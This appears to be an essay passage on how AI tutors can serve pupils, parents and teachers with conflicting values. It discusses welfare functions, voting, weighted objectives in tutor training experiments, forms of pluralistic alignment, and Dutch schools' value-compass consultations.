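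| | Pupil | Teacher | Parent | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5.3 | 1 |
| Hints | 8 | 10 | 3 | 7.0 | 3 |
| Stop | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5.0 | 4 |

Hints have the best average, but stopping is best for whoever likes the result least. One family of welfare functions covers both standards and everything in between:

welfare = (average of score^(1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. As α rises, low scores count for more, until only the lowest matters. (When α is exactly 1, the formula is undefined and the geometric mean is used instead.) Hints still win by 5.4 to 4.9 when α is 2, but stopping wins by 4.8 to 4.7 when α is 3. Harsanyi would set α at 0 and Rawls would raise it without limit, and a school can't tell from the scores which of them is right.

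Scoring also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the parent reports 10 for stopping, 5 for the answer and 0 for hints, stopping gets the best average. Sorensen and colleagues point out that even honest scores may not be comparable, because one person's eight can mean the same as another's five.

People with different goals can each decide a different part of what the tutor does, so nobody has to weigh the pupil's sleep against their progress in algebra. The parent could decide when the tutor is available, the teacher how much help it gives on homework, and the pupil whether hints come as questions or examples. If the parent sets a cut-off of half past nine, the tutor gives hints until then and none afterwards.

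Separate decisions can still combine badly. Suppose the teacher requires three attempts before any hint, and the pupil starts at quarter past nine. The tutor switches off before giving any help, even though both adults would have preferred an early hint. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that this problem is general, because no rule can guarantee two people the final say over their own affairs and also always respect preferences that everyone shares.

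Gabriel describes another approach, proposed by Prasad, in which an AI system's basic goals, its "constitution", need strong endorsement, such as a vote, while people delegate the detailed rules. A school might vote on whether the tutor may ever complete graded work, but let the maths department decide how to word hints.

Another option is for the tutor to give one hint, then stop and send the teacher a note. Suppose everyone ranks this second. The teacher and parent then prefer it to giving the answer, the pupil and parent prefer it to giving hints, and the pupil and teacher prefer it to stopping. It wins each vote two to one, so the cycle among the other three options no longer affects the result, although nobody gets their favourite.

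Finding such an option requires imagination more than it requires a voting rule, and AI may help. Sorensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which DeepMind trained a language model to write consensus statements, and participants preferred these to statements that individual people had written.

### Weights are value judgements

Developers usually combine goals by giving each a weight and adding the weighted scores. Before choosing weights, they can discard any tutor that another tutor matches or beats on every goal. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained several tutors with different penalties for giving away solutions. With a penalty of 1.0, the simulated student's success rate rose by 24.7 percentage points and the tutor gave away the solution in 18.4% of conversations. With a penalty of 1.25, the figures were 29.1 points and 15.1%. Anyone who cares about these two measures should prefer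 the second tutor, whatever weights they use.

With a penalty of 0.75, the tutor raised student success by 25.3 points and gave away the solution in 10.6% of conversations. Compared with the tutor with a penalty of 1.25, it gave up 3.8 points of student success to avoid giving away the solution in another 4.5% of conversations. Experiments of this kind cannot show whether that is a good tradeoff.

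A developer might try to avoid such tradeoffs by making "don't give away the solution" a condition that success can't outweigh, but a firm rule still involves a tradeoff, even if nobody specifies it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried such a rule, giving a fixed negative reward to every conversation that a judge rejected. Leaks fell to 5.3% of conversations, but the student's success rate rose by only 12.6 points. An ordinary penalty of 1.5 had produced almost the same leak rate and a rise of 21.2 points. When the tutor planned its replies privately first, the stricter version raised the success rate by 20.5 points, with leaks in 6.9% of conversations.

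In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a method for pursuing several goals at once on tutoring and other tasks. For tutoring, they used 1,362 conversations about Python programming and measured two goals, accuracy and engagement. After each tutor message, one model simulated the student's reply and another scored that reply on both goals.

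They steered the tutor in two ways. In training, they gave one language model a separate output layer for each goal, so a user could later mix the layers in any proportion. During a conversation, they could have the model draft several replies and use a scoring model to pick the best one for a chosen goal.

| Tutor | Accuracy | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.640 | 0.338 |
| Original, replies picked for accuracy | 0.713 | 0.266 |
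| Original, replies picked for engagement | 0.651 | 0.466 |
| Trained on both goals, replies picked for accuracy | 0.716 | 0.380 |
| Trained on both goals, replies picked for engagement | 0.712 | 0.542 |

Picking the original model's replies for accuracy made the simulated student less engaged. A school choosing between the two versions of the original model should prefer the accurate one if accuracy gets more than about 76% of the weight, and the engaging one otherwise. The 76% threshold comes from the experiment, but the school has to decide how much weight to give accuracy.

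Training on both goals almost eliminated the conflict between them. The accurate version was then ahead by only 0.004 on accuracy and behind by 0.162 on engagement, so a school would have to give accuracy about 98% of the weight to prefer it. People who disagree about weights should therefore first check whether better engineering would reduce their disagreement.

Mixing the layers had much less effect. Going from the accuracy layer alone to the engagement layer alone changed accuracy by about half a point out of 100 and engagement by about a third of a point. A teacher could move a slider that mixed the layers from one end to the other without noticing a difference in the lesson.

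Shen and colleagues weighted the goals equally in training so that none would dominate. This is a sensible default for an experiment, but it isn't neutral. Equal weights make a tenth of a point of engagement worth as much as a tenth of a point of accuracy, although the two scales have no common unit. If the engagement scale had been twice as wide, the 76% would have become 87%.

A goal's assigned weight may also differ from its actual influence on training. According to *PEARL*, which trains tutors on eight qualities, simple averaging lets the qualities whose scores vary most dominate training. If accuracy scores range from 0.68 to 0.72 across practice conversations and engagement scores range from 0.1 to 0.9, a tutor trained on the average will learn almost entirely from engagement, even though the developer gave both goals equal weight.

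### Three kinds of pluralistic tutor

All these methods produce one rule for everyone. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people with different values. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of it.

An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. (In politics, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.) When a 15-year-old asks whether the government should tax carbon, such a tutor would set out the main positions and the reasons for each. This suits discussion, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a range that is too wide produces false balance. It works poorly for homework, because a tutor can explain the reasons for giving the answer, giving a hint or stopping, but it still has to choose one.

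A *steerable* model faithfully follows a perspective that someone specifies. Delegation to schools relies on this, because one school may ask for worked examples and another for questions. If a school tells the tutor only that a family is religious, the tutor may stereotype the family and attribute beliefs to it that it doesn't hold. A specific instruction, such as "don't discuss evolution before the biology unit", leaves the tutor less to infer.

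A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each response as often as a given population would. If 60% of a school's teachers favoured giving hints and 40% favoured giving answers, the tutor would give hints 60% of the time. Preference training tends to exaggerate such majorities. Sorensen and colleagues compared five models, all since replaced, with six versions of them trained to be helpful assistants. The trained versions usually matched people's survey answers less closely than the originals did.

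But restoring the 60% would be unfair to a pupil, who would get an answer on Tuesday and a refusal on Wednesday for no reason. Distributional pluralism makes more sense for a model that predicts how a school's parents would respond to a draft policy, or that plays a range of voters in a civics lesson.

Each form also needs a decision about whose views count. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show how a model's match with overall opinion can mislead. Suppose a school surveys equal numbers of teachers and parents, and 80% of teachers but only 20% of parents favour hints. A model that predicts 20% for teachers and 80% for parents gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right but is badly wrong about both groups.

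Splitting people into smaller groups helps only if each group has enough members to measure. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that specified both a form of pluralism and whose views defined success. Only four of these dealt with Overton pluralism, and all four treated the population as a whole. The reviewers found none that tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup, such as pupils.

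### Asking the people affected

SURF and Kennisnet, the public IT organisations for Dutch education, developed a *value compass* in 2021 to start the discussion before a school buys anything. They worked with the education ministry, the University of Amsterdam and the Rathenau Institute, which studies technology and society. Schools, sector councils and ethics advisers also contributed. *Value Compass for digital transformation of education* groups values under justice, which includes inclusivity; humanity, which includes meaningful contact; and autonomy, which includes privacy and teachers' professional freedom. It doesn't rank the values, because their importance depends on the context.

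An updated version appeared in December 2025. SURF and Kennisnet's *WaardenWijzer voor digitalisering in onderwijs en onderzoek* applies the values to AI, for example by asking what happens to a class's social bonds when each child practises reading alone with an AI coach. It also describes what some institutions have done:

- At VISTA college, a vocational college in South Limburg, staff and students discussed whether to use chatbots in teaching. They concluded that chatbots could support their most important values but also carried risks, then worked out where to use them and how to limit the risks.
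- Utrecht University made public values 15% of the score when suppliers competed to provide a new education system.
- A widely used learning system now lets schools hide the large red line that marked wrong answers, after schools reported that it made some pupils anxious.

SURF and Kennisnet chose these examples to illustrate their own tool. The examples are good evidence that such discussions can change a decision or a product, but they don't show how often this happens.

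In the Utrecht tender, a discussion of values also ended in a weight for public values in the overall score. A supplier who scores 40 points lower (out of 100) than a rival on public values loses 6 points overall but can make them up by scoring about 7 points higher on everything else. If a university regards some practices as unacceptable however well a supplier scores elsewhere, it needs a minimum requirement as well as a weight.

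Neither version of the compass lists pupils or parents as contributors, though the organisations consulted the public on a draft. Students have helped apply it, at VISTA and in a workshop with national student bodies about software that watches students during online exams. But students have less influence when they join a discussion after adults have named the values than when they help name the values themselves.

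A school could go further by choosing pupils, parents and teachers by lot and asking them to judge real tutoring conversations. Sorensen and colleagues suggest testing models against such a "jury", estimating each member's views separately. They note that a jury can deliberately include more people whom a system serves badly, which for a tutor might mean pupils with disabilities or pupils still learning the language of instruction. New York's coalition of pupils, parents and teachers could use a similar method before it reports in April 2027.

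### Can children bargain as equals?

A 14-year-old who meets with a parent and a teacher depends on both and may say whatever pleases them. A seven-year-old can't rank policies. Giving every child a vote wouldn't fix either problem, and letting parents vote for their children would give parents two votes whenever the child disagrees with them.

The veil of ignorance deals with this better than voting does, because the chooser has to consider that they might be the child, even if the child says nothing. Schools can also reduce the pressure by asking pupils anonymously and separately from adults, and by asking about examples instead of principles, since a seven-year-old who can't discuss autonomy can still say which of two replies felt unkind.

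Older pupils can stop using a tutor they dislike, a power that formal procedures overlook. If the adults agree on a tutor that never gives answers, pupils can open another chatbot. Adults therefore have a practical reason, besides fairness, to find a rule that pupils will tolerate. But this power belongs mostly to pupils with their own phones, and it is most useful to those who want answers.

### Thin agreements and permanent minorities

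SURF and Kennisnet kept their descriptions of values as open as possible so that schools could interpret them. The drawback is that two schools can endorse "autonomy" and give an AI tutor opposite instructions about hints. Kennisnet made one value, inclusivity, more specific by turning it into the norm that a learning system should be accessible to all students, and then into the requirement that it meet web accessibility standards. People can check whether a system meets that requirement, but they can also disagree with each step, since a site can meet every standard and still confuse a child.

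Thin agreement is still useful because it rules out the worst tutors and helps people see what they are arguing about. But it can't replace the later decisions, and a company that advertises a tutor as "aligned with shared values" may be hoping to avoid questions about those decisions.

Majority voting can also shut out the minority's goals. Suppose 60% of a class's families prefer exam drill and 40% prefer puzzles. If the class votes before each of ten lessons, it may get ten lessons of drill. It could instead take turns, with six lessons of drill and four of puzzles. This borrows the idea of distributional pluralism but spreads the shares over a term, so that no pupil's share depends on chance.

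Turn-taking doesn't protect very small groups. If one pupil in a class of thirty can't use the tutor without spoken answers, turn-taking would provide them in only one lesson out of thirty, but the pupil needs them in every lesson. A school should guarantee accommodations like this before anyone votes.

### If there is no single target

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that human values don't define one fixed target for AI. People have to decide what the target should be, find out what others want, and cope with the target changing. Großmann accepts that principles from a fair process are more plausible than a single correct set of values, but objects that this only moves the problem to defining a fair process.

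The homework example supports this. Majority voting produced a cycle, and the welfare function ranked either hints or stopping first, depending on α. If the pupil, parent and teacher disagree about α, they can't settle it by voting unless they have already agreed on a voting rule.

But people can disagree less about how to combine goals than about the goals themselves. People who will never agree about drill may agree that nobody should set the order of votes secretly, that the losing side should get some of the lessons, and that the school should review the rule in a year. They often accept a decision they dislike because they accept how it was made. The regress of deciding how to decide stops when people stop objecting. Schools settle most things this way, though it is less satisfying than a proof.

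Changing preferences are harder to deal with. Großmann points out that AI systems can alter the preferences by which people later judge them. The Turkish students whose tutor followed their instructions kept asking for answers, while those whose tutor withheld solutions learned to offer attempts. If a school gives every class the same tutor for a year and then polls the pupils, the poll will partly measure the tutor's influence. Polling pupils before the tutor arrives would help, as would giving classes different tutors for a term and letting them swap before anyone votes.
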